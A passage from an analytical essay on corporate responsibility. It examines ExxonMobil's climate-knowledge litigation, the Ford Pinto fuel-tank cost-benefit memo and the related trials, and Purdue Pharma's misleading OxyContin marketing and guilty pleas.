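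*New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that Massachusetts, which is suing the company for deceiving consumers, has since put more internal documents on the record. One is a 1992 paper on drilling in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska and Canada. It concluded that thinner ice would make offshore operations "easier and less costly", according to *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (Regunberg, 2026). Regunberg advocates holding the industry liable, and the case has not gone to trial. If his description is accurate, the paper shows that people at the company considered the forecast good enough for business planning, which is better evidence of belief than a memo that only summarises the science. It does not show that senior managers acted on it.

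### ExxonMobil's defence

ExxonMobil denies that it hid what it knew about the climate. It argues that its scientists published their work, that governments and universities had the same science, and that customers burn the fuel.

The publishing defence has a good deal of truth in it. The 72 peer-reviewed papers are strong evidence against the idea that Exxon kept its scientists' work secret, and in this respect the company behaved far better than the sponsors of the Saranac mouse experiments. Outsiders could have worked out almost everything in the internal memos for themselves, so a claim that Exxon withheld the discovery of global warming would fail.

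But publishing the papers does not rebut the charge of deception. Few voters read journals on atmospheric chemistry, and many more saw the chief executive on television. Employing its own climate scientists also made Exxon credible, so its doubts could make people think that experts disagreed. The defence also conflicts with Exxon's public claims that the science was unsettled, just as the tobacco companies' version conflicted with their own public claims.

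The argument that customers share the blame is stronger for fuel than for cigarettes. Drivers and households got heat and transport from the fuel, often with no practical substitute, and they released most of the carbon dioxide themselves. It would be unfair to blame one supplier for all the damage. But burning petrol is its normal use, so Exxon can't call it misuse. Many of the people most at risk bought little of the fuel or had not been born. Customers also had no part in what the company told them about the risks.

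### Why New York lost

New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil in 2018, accusing it of misleading investors about how it planned for climate regulation. After a twelve-day trial with eighteen witnesses, the judge ruled for the company on every claim (Ostrager 2019, *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*).

The case concerned statements from late 2013 to 2016, mainly two reports published in March 2014. ExxonMobil had told investors that it allowed for future carbon costs in its planning. The state alleged that the company's internal practice was different, and that it had built a "Potemkin village" to look prepared. ExxonMobil answered in its *Exxon Pre Trial Brief* (2019) that it used a "proxy cost of carbon" in its long-range forecasts of energy demand and a separate greenhouse gas cost in the budgets of projects where it applied. The judge found no false or misleading statement about either cost,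 according to Jones Day's *Court Rejects New York Attorney General's Hyperbolic Complaint* (2020). He added that no reasonable investor would have based a decision on speculative costs for 2030 and 2040.

Proof that Exxon had predicted global warming could not have won this case for New York. The state's main claim was under the Martin Act, its securities law, which requires a false or misleading statement important enough to matter to a reasonable investor, but not an intent to deceive. Old memos are most useful for proving intent, so they could not supply the proof of such a statement that the state lacked. The state also brought two fraud claims that did require intent, but dropped them on the last day of the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Mobil Beats New York's Climate-Change Accounting Case*.

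ExxonMobil did not dispute that greenhouse gases contribute to climate change. The judge wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case," and that he did not mean to absolve the company of responsibility for its emissions.

His view of what matters to investors is somewhat doubtful. ExxonMobil had agreed to publish the two reports in return for shareholders withdrawing two proposals, so some shareholders evidently cared about the subject, even if it did not affect when they bought or sold. But the state produced no investor who claimed to have been misled, and it let its deadline to appeal pass in January 2020, as Anderson (2020), a lawyer for ExxonMobil, told a federal appeals court.

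### Where the damages suits stand in late 2026

States, cities and counties have brought a different kind of case, asking oil companies to pay for damage from warming. Many rely on public nuisance, a claim that someone has unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares, such as safety. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, brought the most important of these cases in 2018, against ExxonMobil and Suncor. It has not reached trial, but the U.S. Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026 on whether it can proceed. The ruling could determine what happens to more than two dozen similar claims, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026).

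The companies argue that, under the Clean Air Act and the structure of the Constitution, only federal law can govern pollution that crosses state borders. The Trump administration supports them. Boulder's lawyer replied that the case "is not about emissions. It's about deception" (Drugmand, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, 2026). Several justices doubted the constitutional argument, but Justice Kavanaugh said that a "wall of precedent" stood against such state suits. Others asked whether the Court should hear the case before Colorado's courts had finished with it. *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Justice Alito is not taking part and that a 4–4 split would send the case back to the state court. The Court had not ruled by early December.

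Boulder's emphasis on deception helps it with federal law but makes the damages harder to prove. The link from emissions to heat and wildfire is fairly direct, but if the wrong is deception, Boulder has to show that people or governments would have burned less fuel had the companies been honest, and how much of the damage that would have prevented.

Meanwhile, state judges have let several other suits continue:

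- In Connecticut, the attorney general's consumer fraud case against ExxonMobil moved to discovery in late 2025, according to the Center for Climate Integrity's *Connecticut Wins Major Ruling Against Exxon, Sending Climate Deception Case Toward Trial* (2025).
- In Washington, a judge ruled in July 2026 that oil companies must face a suit over the death of Juliana Leon in the 2021 heat wave, according to Law360's *Exxon, Chevron Can't Exit Climate Suit Over Wash. Heat Death*.
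- In Oregon, a judge denied all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss a suit seeking over $51 billion, as the plaintiff, Multnomah County (2026), announced in November.

These rulings let claims proceed without deciding whether they are true. A Supreme Court decision for the companies could still end many of the suits, and Republicans in Congress have introduced bills to shield the industry.

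### When a forecast creates a duty

As a rough guide, a precaution against an uncertain harm is worth taking when

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the forecast is right, *H* is the harm the precaution would prevent and *C* is its cost. A cheap precaution can therefore make sense on a shaky forecast, while an expensive one needs a better forecast or a larger benefit. So no single date marks when Exxon knew enough, because the answer depends on what people think it should have done.

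The case for the most demanding response, that Exxon should have stopped selling oil, is weak. The world depended on oil in the 1980s, and rivals would have replaced much of what Exxon stopped selling. If a company supplied 3% of the world's fossil carbon and others made up four-fifths of that after it closed, global emissions would fall by only 0.6%. A duty to plan for a gradual move away from oil, or at least not to fight one, is easier to defend.

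Obstruction could do much more damage. Suppose a lobbying campaign delays by five years a policy that would have cut global emissions by 10%. The delay adds half a year's worth of the world's emissions, as much as closing the company would save in about 83 years. Even if the campaign had only a one-in-ten chance of causing the delay, the expected damage would equal what closing would save in about eight years. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how far Exxon's statements changed policy, but the example shows how a company with a small share of emissions could have a large share of the responsibility for delay.

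The duty not to mislead doesn't depend on how good the forecast is. A company that thinks the models are poor may say so, but it may not deny what its own scientists tell it, even if they turn out to be wrong.

A company must have some confidence in its forecast before it has a duty to warn, and Exxon had enough by the mid-1980s, when its own models and outside ones broadly agreed. Government and university scientists were already warning the public, which made Exxon's silence less harmful than the asbestos companies'. But a warning from an oil company would have been unusually credible, because it had so much to lose by giving one. Exxon could reasonably have added that the size of the warming was uncertain and that scientists expected to detect it around 2000. Once the IPCC announced the detection in 1995, Exxon no longer had its best reason for asking people to wait.

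## Weighing lives against costs: the Ford Pinto

Exxon could only guess what acting on its climate forecasts would cost, but Ford could calculate the cost of most fixes for the Pinto's fuel tank to the cent, and many came to less than $10 a car. The company has become the standard example of a business that weighed such costs against human lives and let people burn. There is real evidence against Ford, but the most famous piece, a cost memo, was about a different hazard.

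### Dowie's story

Mark Dowie's Mother Jones article *Pinto Madness* (1977) made the case famous. By his account, Ford took the Pinto from conception to production in under 25 months, when 43 was normal. Lee Iacocca, the executive behind the car, wanted it to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. Crash tests before the launch showed that rear-end collisions easily ruptured the fuel tank, but Ford was already tooling its factories. Ford then left the tank unchanged for years, Dowie wrote, because an internal analysis showed that an $11 improvement would cost more than the 180 burn deaths a year it would prevent. He estimated that Pinto fires had killed 500 to 900 people who would otherwise have escaped serious injury.

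Dowie also wrote that Ford's accountants had found it cheaper to pay victims than to fix the car. This is the version most people know, and Grey and Segerie repeated it in their 2025 survey of AI risks.

### What the memo compared

Two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, wrote the memo in 1973. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reprinted their figures:

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
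|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million cars and light trucks | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

According to its heading, the table concerns a rollover test, which measures how much fuel leaks when a car turns over, but the Pinto became notorious for fires after rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles were the sales of all manufacturers in the United States, whereas Ford was making about half a million Pintos a year. The Pinto had also been on sale since 1970, so a memo from 1973 cannot explain the car's design.

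Ford wrote the memo for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, to argue against a proposed rule. Its calculation did not include lawsuits or settlements. The $200,000 figure was NHTSA's own 1972 estimate of what a traffic death cost society, rounded down from $200,725. Dowie reported the figure's source and said the car industry had pressed the agency to produce one. He also reported that Ford's chief safety lobbyist had attached the memo to a letter to the government, which suggests it was not a secret confession.

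### Doing the sum again

The memo may have been the wrong evidence about the Pinto, but it was an argument for letting 180 people a year burn to death. The strength of that argument depends mostly on the value of a life.

Lost earnings and other lost productivity made up $173,300 of NHTSA's figure of $200,725 per death, and the victim's pain and suffering made up $10,000. By that method, a retired person's death costs society very little. The US Transportation Department now bases its figure on what people will pay to reduce a small risk to themselves. If each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million, the department's figure for 2024, to prevent one expected death.

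Consumer prices rose about 7.1-fold between 1973 and 2024. The same sum then becomes:

| Item | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 180 deaths | $13.7 million | $2,466 million |
| 180 serious burns | $476,000 | $86 million |
| 2,100 vehicles | $4,970 | $10 million |
| **Total benefit** | | **$2,562 million** |
| **Cost for 12.5 million vehicles** | $78 | **$975 million** |

The benefit is now about 2.6 times the cost, and the change would be worth making at any value of life above roughly $4.9 million. Inflation alone would raise the memo's $200,000 per life to only $1.4 million, so nearly all of the reversal comes from the newer way of valuing a life.

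The memo was fragile even at 1973 prices. A burn specialist told Dowie that car fires injure about ten people for each one they kill, while Ford had assumed equal numbers. With 1,800 injuries at $67,000, the total benefit rises to $158 million, which is more than the cost. (Some of those extra injuries would have been minor, so this probably overstates the correction.)

Regulators have had trouble with such estimates too. In 1983 NHTSA estimated that its fuel leak standard was preventing 400 deaths a year at $8.50 per car. When it looked again in 1990, it found fewer fires in car crashes but no effect on deaths.

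### The evidence in Grimshaw

In May 1972 Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway. A car hit it from behind at an estimated 28 to 37 miles per hour, and the Pinto burst into flames. Gray died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his entire body. In 1978 a jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge ruled that Ford would get a new trial unless Grimshaw accepted a reduction in punitive damages to $3.5 million. Both sides appealed, and the California Court of Appeal left the reduced award in place in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981).

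According to evidence described by the appeal judges, the Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle with only 9 or 10 inches of crush space, and exposed bolts on the axle housing could puncture it. In Ford's tests, the tank failed at 21 miles per hour. Prototypes with a rubber bladder in the tank or a stiffer rear structure passed at about that speed. In April 1971, managers discussed a report on how much Ford would save by putting off even minimal fixes.

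Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior management knew the tank was vulnerable and went ahead to save money. Copp was the main witness against Ford and later said he had been a major source for Dowie, so the magazine's story and the court's findings are not independent. But Copp's successor confirmed that the test results had gone up the chain of command.

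The judges concluded that Ford had acted with "conscious disregard" of the probability of injury. This counted as malice under California law, though it is closer to recklessness than to spite. Ford objected that a safer design is almost always possible, so nearly every design decision could count as disregarding a possible injury. The judges agreed that the test should be *probable* injury, but thought the jury had understood this from the rest of its instructions.

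The prices in the opinion give a rough estimate of how many lives a fix for the Pinto's actual defect would have had to save to be worth the money. A stronger rear structure, a smooth axle housing, a better bumper and more crush space would together have cost $15.30 per car, or $30.6 million for 2 million cars. At the memo's $200,000 per life, these changes would have had to save 153 people. At today's value of a life, converted to 1973 prices, the number falls to 16. A protective shield between the tank and the axle housing cost only $2.35 per car, and even at the memo's value it would have been worth fitting if it saved 24 lives. Counting burn injuries would lower all of these thresholds.

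These prices come from evidence that an appeal court had to interpret in favour of the side that won at trial, and Ford's engineers doubted that some of the fixes would work. Even so, the shield looks like good value, and Ford fitted one to the recalled cars in 1978.

### How dangerous the Pinto was

NHTSA counted 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto crashes with fire between 1970 and mid-1977. Dowie's lower estimate was more than 18 times as high. NHTSA did not establish how many of the 27 would have survived without the fire.

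The law professor Gary Schwartz reassessed the case in 1991 and rejected the picture of the Pinto as a firetrap. The philosopher John Danley reports many of his figures in *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005):

- **All fatal crashes:** the Pinto's death rate was 8.7% below the average for subcompact cars in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976.
- **Fatal crashes with fire:** the Pinto had 7.0 a year per million cars, against 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles.
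- **Fatal rear-end crashes with fire:** the Pinto's rate was 2.74, against 2.24 for comparable cars, or about 22% higher.

The rear-end comparison is the relevant one for the defect, but it is also the least reliable. The comparison group included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank in the back, and the Pinto's figures included later cars that already had the improvements.

These figures are compatible with the findings in *Grimshaw*, because a car with an average death rate can still have a defect that its maker should have spent a few dollars to remove. Only about 4% of fatal crashes at the time involved fire, and about 15% of those were rear-end collisions, so even a serious weakness in the tank could have little effect on a car's overall death rate.

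Rival cars leaked as well. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Status Report* (1973) lists six tests in which cars, including a Pinto, were struck from behind at 36 to 40 miles per hour. Fuel leaked in all six, and the only spontaneous fire was in the test of a Toyota Corona. These results weaken the charge that the Pinto was uniquely bad, but they do not rebut the evidence of failures at 21 miles per hour.

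### How the danger looked from inside Ford

In 1999 the sociologists Matthew Lee and David Ermann argued that nobody at Ford had made the cold decision that Dowie described. Placing the tank behind the axle was normal in American small cars, and there was not yet a federal standard for fuel leaks in rear-end crashes. NHTSA kept changing its proposed test, from a moving barrier to a harsher fixed one. Ford chose to meet the milder test by 1973. Many of its engineers thought the early crash results inconclusive and distrusted unfamiliar solutions such as the bladder. On this account, people in separate departments followed ordinary routines and never saw the danger as a choice between money and lives.

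Lee and Ermann also doubted that the recall proved much. NHTSA made its test unusually severe. It used a heavy car instead of the standard barrier, added weights to push the car's nose under the Pinto, and ran the test with a full tank of petrol and the headlights on as a possible source of ignition. An agency engineer later conceded that most small cars would have failed, but compared Ford to a shoplifter who complains that his friends got away with it.

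Their account explains the behaviour of most of Ford's staff better than Dowie's does, but it is less convincing about the people at the top. People who follow a routine without thinking do not usually complain about it, yet Copp testified that two senior engineers had complained to him that management would not change the design if the change cost money.

Dennis Gioia, who became Ford's recall coordinator in 1973 and later a professor of management, explained in 1992 why he had not pressed for a recall of the Pinto. His office handled many possible defects at once, and he had learned to look for frequent failures or a clear pattern. He had few reports of Pintos burning after low-speed collisions. Seeing the wreck of one burned car disturbed him enough to raise the problem, but the group that reviewed it found nothing it would normally act on. Gioia, who drove a Pinto himself at the time,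 voted with the others against a recall.

The habits that let Gioia get through the work also kept him from seeing the reports as an ethical problem, though he did not offer this as an excuse. Waiting for many failures before acting is a reasonable rule for a faulty window winder but a poor one for fires, because a defect can be well worth fixing before it has killed enough people to form a pattern.

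### The Indiana trial

In August 1978 a van struck a 1973 Pinto on an Indiana highway, and the fire killed three young women, Judy Ann and Lynn Marie Ulrich and their cousin Donna. Ford had announced its recall two months earlier, but the notice for this car did not arrive until 1979. A local prosecutor charged Ford with reckless homicide, and the company faced a maximum fine of $30,000.

Ford's defence cost about $1 million, while the prosecutor had roughly $20,000 and some volunteers. The judge excluded Ford's tests of earlier Pintos from evidence. A hospital worker testified that Judy Ann had told him the car had stopped on the road so the women could retrieve a fuel cap. His testimony implied a much more violent impact than the prosecution had claimed, which made it harder to blame the tank. The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980.

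The law professor Richard Epstein, in *Is Pinto a Criminal?* (1980), argued that the case should never have gone to court. Civil law requires manufacturers to take precautions whose benefits exceed their costs, so it allows for some preventable accidents. He thought it perverse to let a company make that calculation under civil law and then convict it for doing so. He wanted proof that people at Ford had believed the car was unreasonably dangerous. Ford's engineers let their families drive Pintos, which suggests that they didn't believe it was.

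Epstein is right that trading cost against safety cannot be a crime in itself. But he also said that an honest mistake in the calculation should make no difference to a criminal case, which is generous to a company that stands to profit from the mistake. An engineer can sincerely believe a car is safe enough because his employer has taught him how much risk to accept.

### Legal liability and moral blame

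A jury punished Ford in California and another cleared it in Indiana, so each side can cite a verdict. Danley used the case to ask how far anyone can infer moral blame from a legal judgment. The Gray family's claim, for example, went to the jury only under strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. The rule is justified partly because the manufacturer can spread the cost over all its customers, whether or not it was at fault. The family's award is therefore not evidence that Ford behaved badly.

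Grimshaw's punitive damages are more relevant than the acquittal, because they required a finding about Ford's state of mind. The acquittal is less informative than it seems, because it came under the criminal standard of proof, without some of the most damaging tests in evidence, and in a case that *Polishing up the Pinto* describes as narrowly about the recall rather than the car's design. The Pinto met every federal standard when Ford sold it, but that doesn't settle the moral question, since Ford had lobbied against a stricter standard.

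### What was wrong with the trade-off

Every carmaker leaves out some safety equipment, because a car with all of it would be too heavy and expensive for most people to buy. A company that declines to spend $50 million on a part that would save ten lives has treated those lives as worth less than $5 million each, even if nobody calculated that figure. Many people who hear about the memo feel that a company has already gone wrong when it puts a dollar value on a life, but writing the figure down at least lets someone object that it is too low.

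The objection is stronger when the people who save the money are not the people who face the danger. If a safety rule adds $11 to the price of every car, drivers pay most of the cost and also get the protection, so weighing the two is fairly close to what a careful buyer would do. If a company leaves out the protection and keeps the $11 as profit, it is weighing its own gain against other people's lives. That is unfair without some form of agreement from those people, however high a value the company puts on their lives.

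The memo priced a life too low, which is a more serious fault. Ford can fairly say that it used the government's number, but a number suitable for a regulatory filing was not necessarily suitable for deciding what to put in a car. Ford had the resources to ask whether its customers valued their lives at about what they would have earned.

The strongest complaint is that Ford kept the trade-off from its buyers. They could tell that a Pinto was small and cheap and would fare badly in a collision with a lorry, but not that bolts faced the fuel tank or that the tank had failed in tests at 21 miles per hour. Ford could have offered the $15.30 package as an option and explained what it was for. Some buyers would have refused it, but they would have accepted the risk knowingly. Disclosure would not have solved everything, since a 13-year-old passenger does not choose the car. A cheap fix for a lethal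 defect should therefore usually be standard equipment, and disclosure is better suited to expensive improvements about which sensible buyers disagree.

### What juries teach companies

Two weeks before *Grimshaw* went to the jury, a California Supreme Court decision encouraged manufacturers to weigh a design's risks against its benefits. Schwartz thought many companies were reluctant to do so because jurors found such weighing unconscionable.

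Viscusi, the economist who studied smokers' beliefs about risk, tested this reaction in experiments published in 2000. Nearly 500 adults eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that had decided against a safety improvement, and people later burned to death in its cars. The participants then decided whether to award punitive damages, and how much. In some versions, the company had first compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives it would save, and the value it used varied.

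The mock jurors tended to punish a company more if it had done a formal analysis before taking the risk. Using a higher value of life in the analysis could make the award even larger. One likely reason is that jurors start from that figure and feel they must go well above it to send a message. Jurors also know that the deaths happened, which makes the deaths seem more predictable than they were.

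People answering a questionnaire neither hear lawyers argue nor deliberate with eleven other jurors, so real juries may behave differently. But a company's lawyers don't need to be certain to advise caution. If a written analysis might multiply a jury's award, the legally safest course for the company is to make the same decision without one, or to discuss it only in unrecorded conversations. Customers are then no safer, and the company knows less about the danger, as do any courts or regulators that later investigate.

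Courts could reduce this incentive without excusing bad decisions. A judge could tell jurors that weighing costs against lives is lawful and expected, and ask them to judge whether the company used honest estimates, put a defensible value on a life, considered the cheaper fixes and told buyers about any serious remaining danger. Ford would then have gained nothing by having no memo, and would still have had to explain why it left out a $2.35 shield.

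## Selling a dangerous product as safe: Purdue Pharma and the Sackler family

Ford didn't tell Pinto buyers that the fuel tank was weak. Purdue Pharma went further by falsely telling doctors that its painkiller OxyContin was less addictive than other opioids. Purdue's wrongdoing lay mainly in how it sold the drug, which was legal and government-approved and gave many patients real relief.

### The drug and its label

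OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid with about the same potential for abuse as morphine. The tablets release it slowly, so a patient can take one every twelve hours instead of a shorter-acting pill every six. In Purdue's trials, the tablets were as safe and effective as ordinary oxycodone. A medical reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw no evidence that they were better and wrote in October 1995, "I would not allow a 'better' claim." This account comes from the *Agreed Statement of Facts* that a Purdue affiliate signed in 2007, when it pleaded guilty in federal court in Virginia.

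OxyContin's label, which the FDA approved in December 1995, said that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue had no clinical study showing that OxyContin was less open to abuse. The theory was plausible, because a drug that enters the blood gradually gives less of a high, but it applied only if people swallowed the tablet whole. Crushing the tablet delivers the full dose at once, as *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* explains. Purdue's own study found that an abuser could extract about 68% of the oxycodone from a 10 mg tablet for injection.

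### What the sales force told doctors

In early 1995 Purdue held focus groups with forty doctors about prescribing the drug for pain not caused by cancer. Some of them worried about addiction and called the potential for abuse its "biggest negative". John Brownlee, the federal prosecutor in the Virginia case, told the Senate that Purdue understood that a company with a long-lasting, less addictive painkiller would dominate the market (*Testimony of The Honorable John L. Brownlee*, 2007). Purdue's drug was long-lasting, but it was not less addictive.

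Purdue's affiliate admitted that from December 1995 to June 2001 some supervisors and employees promoted OxyContin "with the intent to defraud or mislead". Sales representatives told some doctors that the drug caused no "buzz" and that doctors could use it to "weed out" addicts. In 1997, supervisors and employees noted that many doctors wrongly thought oxycodone was weaker than morphine, and decided not to do anything that might correct the mistake.

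Purdue taught its sales staff a claim that it had earlier deleted from its launch material. In October 1995 it sent the FDA material claiming that OxyContin produced "fewer 'peaks and valleys'" in the blood than ordinary oxycodone. The agency suggested showing both drugs on the graph so that readers could judge for themselves, but Purdue deleted the claim instead. Three years later, at a training session for all its district sales managers, a pharmacist working for Purdue revived the claim, using a graph that did not show the actual trial data. From about 1999, Purdue let some new representatives draw their own versions of the graph during training at headquarters. According to JURIST's *OxyContin maker pleads guilty to misleading public on drug addictiveness* (2007), when the affiliate pleaded guilty, the company said that some employees had made inaccurate statements to doctors, a description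 that omits Purdue's role in training them.

Purdue also used bonuses to push its sales representatives to sell more. They earned an average of $55,000 a year, plus bonuses of $15,000 to $240,000, according to *Harmful Marketing*. The company increased the number of representatives from 318 to 671 and its list of targeted doctors from 33,000 to 94,000. OxyContin prescriptions rose from about 300,000 in 1996 to nearly 6 million in 2001, and the drug brought in about $2.8 billion between its launch and June 2001.

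### The withdrawal data

Purdue sponsored a trial of low doses of OxyContin in patients with osteoarthritis, who stopped taking the drug during scheduled breaks. In February 1999, staff at a British affiliate sent Purdue a list of eight patients with possible withdrawal symptoms. The staff cautioned that some symptoms might be returning pain, but thought it "safer to over report, than under report this potential problem".

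Purdue employees then helped write the journal article, which came out in March 2000. It mentioned two patients who had withdrawal symptoms after stopping higher doses. But it said that nobody had reported withdrawal syndrome during the scheduled breaks, and concluded that patients on less than 60 mg a day could stop without tapering. Purdue sent the article to its entire sales force as a marketing aid.

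In February 2001 a review of the data found eleven patients with possible withdrawal symptoms. An employee asked a supervisor whether to write up the findings or if this would "add to the current negative press". The supervisor decided against writing them up. Between that review and the end of June, Purdue distributed another 10,615 copies of the article to sales representatives.

In the summer of 2026, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as the journal is now called, refused a request to retract the article because the editors saw no evidence of fabrication or falsification, according to Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal won't retract oxycodone paper despite author request, citing no 'falsification'*. One co-author first supported retraction, then changed his mind and called the paper completely accurate. He had earlier said that he told a grand jury he did not get all the information he needed to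 write it correctly. Even if every statement in an article is accurate, it can mislead doctors if its sponsor withholds data that would change their minds.

### What reached the top of the company

In February 2000 the federal prosecutor in Maine wrote to every practising doctor in the state about illegal use of OxyContin. By March, employees in different parts of Purdue had received reports that the drug was being abused and diverted into illegal hands. Some of the company's sales staff had also given warnings, according to KFF Health News' *Purdue Pharma, Executives Plead Guilty to Misbranding OxyContin, Fined $634.5M*. In November Purdue qualified its statement about abuse to cover only tablets "used properly for the management of pain", but some representatives kept making the old claims.

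What the owners knew is less clear. Three Sackler brothers bought the company in 1952, and the families of two of them, Mortimer and Raymond, owned it when OxyContin came out. The agreed statement refers only to "certain" supervisors and employees. Three senior executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours in 2007 but did not admit knowing all the facts in the statement. The Justice Department sealed the investigators' record, according to ProMarket.

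Raymond's son Richard followed the marketing closely. In an August 1996 email, he proposed a press release about OxyContin's success, according to *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*. The email shows that he cared about sales, but it doesn't show that he knew the sales claims were false. By February 2001, when he was Purdue's president, he knew about the abuse. He wrote in an email, "We have to hammer on the abusers in every way possible." Massachusetts later quoted that email in a lawsuit against the family.

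### Two guilty pleas

In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misbranding, which means selling a drug with false or misleading labelling, in this case with intent to defraud or mislead. Purdue Pharma did not plead guilty and went on selling OxyContin. Corporate Crime Reporter asked the company why the affiliate had taken the conviction and got no answer. One likely reason is that a conviction can shut a drugmaker out of federal health programmes.

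Purdue Frederick agreed to pay $600 million, which Brownlee put at 90% of the profit on OxyContin during the period of the offence. By that figure, Purdue kept about a tenth of the profit, and it still had a drug whose sales were growing. Purdue Pharma also accepted five years of compliance measures and independent reviews.

Purdue Pharma itself pleaded guilty in November 2020. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, it admitted to conduct that ran from May 2007, the month of the first pleas, until at least March 2017:

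- It told the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) that it had an effective programme against diversion, while marketing opioids to more than 100 prescribers whom it had good reason to suspect of diverting them.
- It counted those prescribers' prescriptions in the data it gave the DEA to get permission to manufacture more.
- It paid two doctors through a speaker programme to prescribe more of its opioids, and paid an electronic health records company to steer orders its way.

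These were different crimes from the first, so the 2007 case was not a specific warning about them. But after 2007, nobody running Purdue could use the most important excuse, that they did not know people were abusing OxyContin on a large scale or that the company's sales operation had broken the law to promote it. "Good reason to suspect" is a lower standard than actual knowledge, and a company could in theory meet it through disorganisation alone. That explanation is hard to believe for Purdue, which was under compliance review and whose product had already caused a national scandal. The government also alleged that Purdue representatives met more than 300 times with one doctor whom patients called "the Candyman". If that is true, Purdue was at least reckless about where his prescriptions went.

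Judge Madeline Cox Arleo sentenced Purdue on 28 April 2026, after more than 40 victims and relatives spoke. She called its conduct "a purposeful, intentional and sophisticated crime scheme", Mulvihill reports. The federal government will collect $225 million, about 4% of the fine and forfeiture she imposed. Arleo had sent drug dealers to prison for selling OxyContin, but could not jail anyone at Purdue because prosecutors had charged only the company. She also blamed the authorities for missing chances to stop Purdue, telling the victims, "Your government failed you," according to Insurance Journal's *Purdue Pharma Receives $5.5B Sentence, Paving Way for Opioid Settlement* (2026).

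### Did the marketing cause the deaths?

The two guilty pleas prove deception, but they don't establish how many people died because of it. Individual patients had great trouble proving that the deception had injured them. In *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc*, the 2007 decision accepting the first pleas, Judge Jones listed several lawsuits that had failed on this point. Purdue argued that each insurer seeking repayment would have to show that a particular representative had misled a particular doctor, who then prescribed OxyContin because of it. It also argued that any misconduct by the patient or the doctor would break the causal link between its conduct and the harm.

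Researchers can avoid that problem by comparing whole populations. Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021) did this in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, using an old prescription rule. When OxyContin came out, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe the most tightly controlled legal drugs on a three-copy form, with one copy each for the doctor, the pharmacy and the state. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Purdue's market research before the launch found little interest in the drug in these "triplicate" states and recommended promoting it only in the others.

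The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much overdose deaths changed in each group of states. To use invented numbers, suppose deaths rose from 5 to 12 per 100,000 people in the other states and from 6 to 9 in the triplicate states. The increases are 7 and 3, so the other states had an extra increase of 4. The comparison removes fixed differences between the groups, along with anything that affected both equally, such as a national change in attitudes to pain. It is valid only if deaths would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both groups.

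Before 1996, the triplicate states had more overdose deaths, but the trends in the two groups were similar. By 2000, the other states were receiving over 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person, and their death rates soon overtook those of the triplicate states. Alpert and colleagues estimate that if the other states had had triplicate rules at the launch, their drug overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017 would have been 34% lower on average, and their opioid overdose deaths 45% lower.

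Several checks support the idea that OxyContin was responsible for the gap in deaths. Hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that the triplicate rules mostly did not cover, was about equally common in both groups of states. Indiana and Michigan had dropped their triplicate rules two years before the launch, and their deaths rose much as they did in states that had never had them. This suggests that the old rules had not made doctors lastingly more cautious. All five triplicate states dropped their rules by 2004, yet the gap in deaths persisted.

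The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only five triplicate states, and there are no state-by-state figures for Purdue's early marketing. In place of those figures, the study used company documents and payments to doctors from 2013 to 2016, which were 44% to 71% higher per person in the other states. The triplicate rules also discouraged prescriptions of some rival opioids, so OxyContin may not account for all of the 34%. But the triplicate states received some OxyContin too, and the comparison leaves out the harm it did there. The result is good evidence that the launch and marketing caused a large share of the deaths, but the exact percentage does not measure Purdue's share of the blame.

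### What others contributed

Many doctors were already moving towards opioids. In 1996 two professional societies issued a joint statement supporting their use for chronic pain, and many states then removed penalties for long-term, high-dose prescribing, according to *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle*. A campaign to treat pain as a "fifth vital sign" encouraged doctors to ask every patient about it. Doctors who prescribed carefully on the basis of Purdue's claims were among the people it deceived, but those who ran pill mills were not deceived and bear much of the blame for what they sold.

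The FDA approved the sentence about abuse without a study to support it, which gave the sales force an official statement to quote. By 2003 the DEA had concluded that Purdue's marketing "very much exacerbated" the abuse, according to *Pills and the damage done*, yet the DEA kept approving production. Purdue's lies to the DEA only partly excuse that failure.

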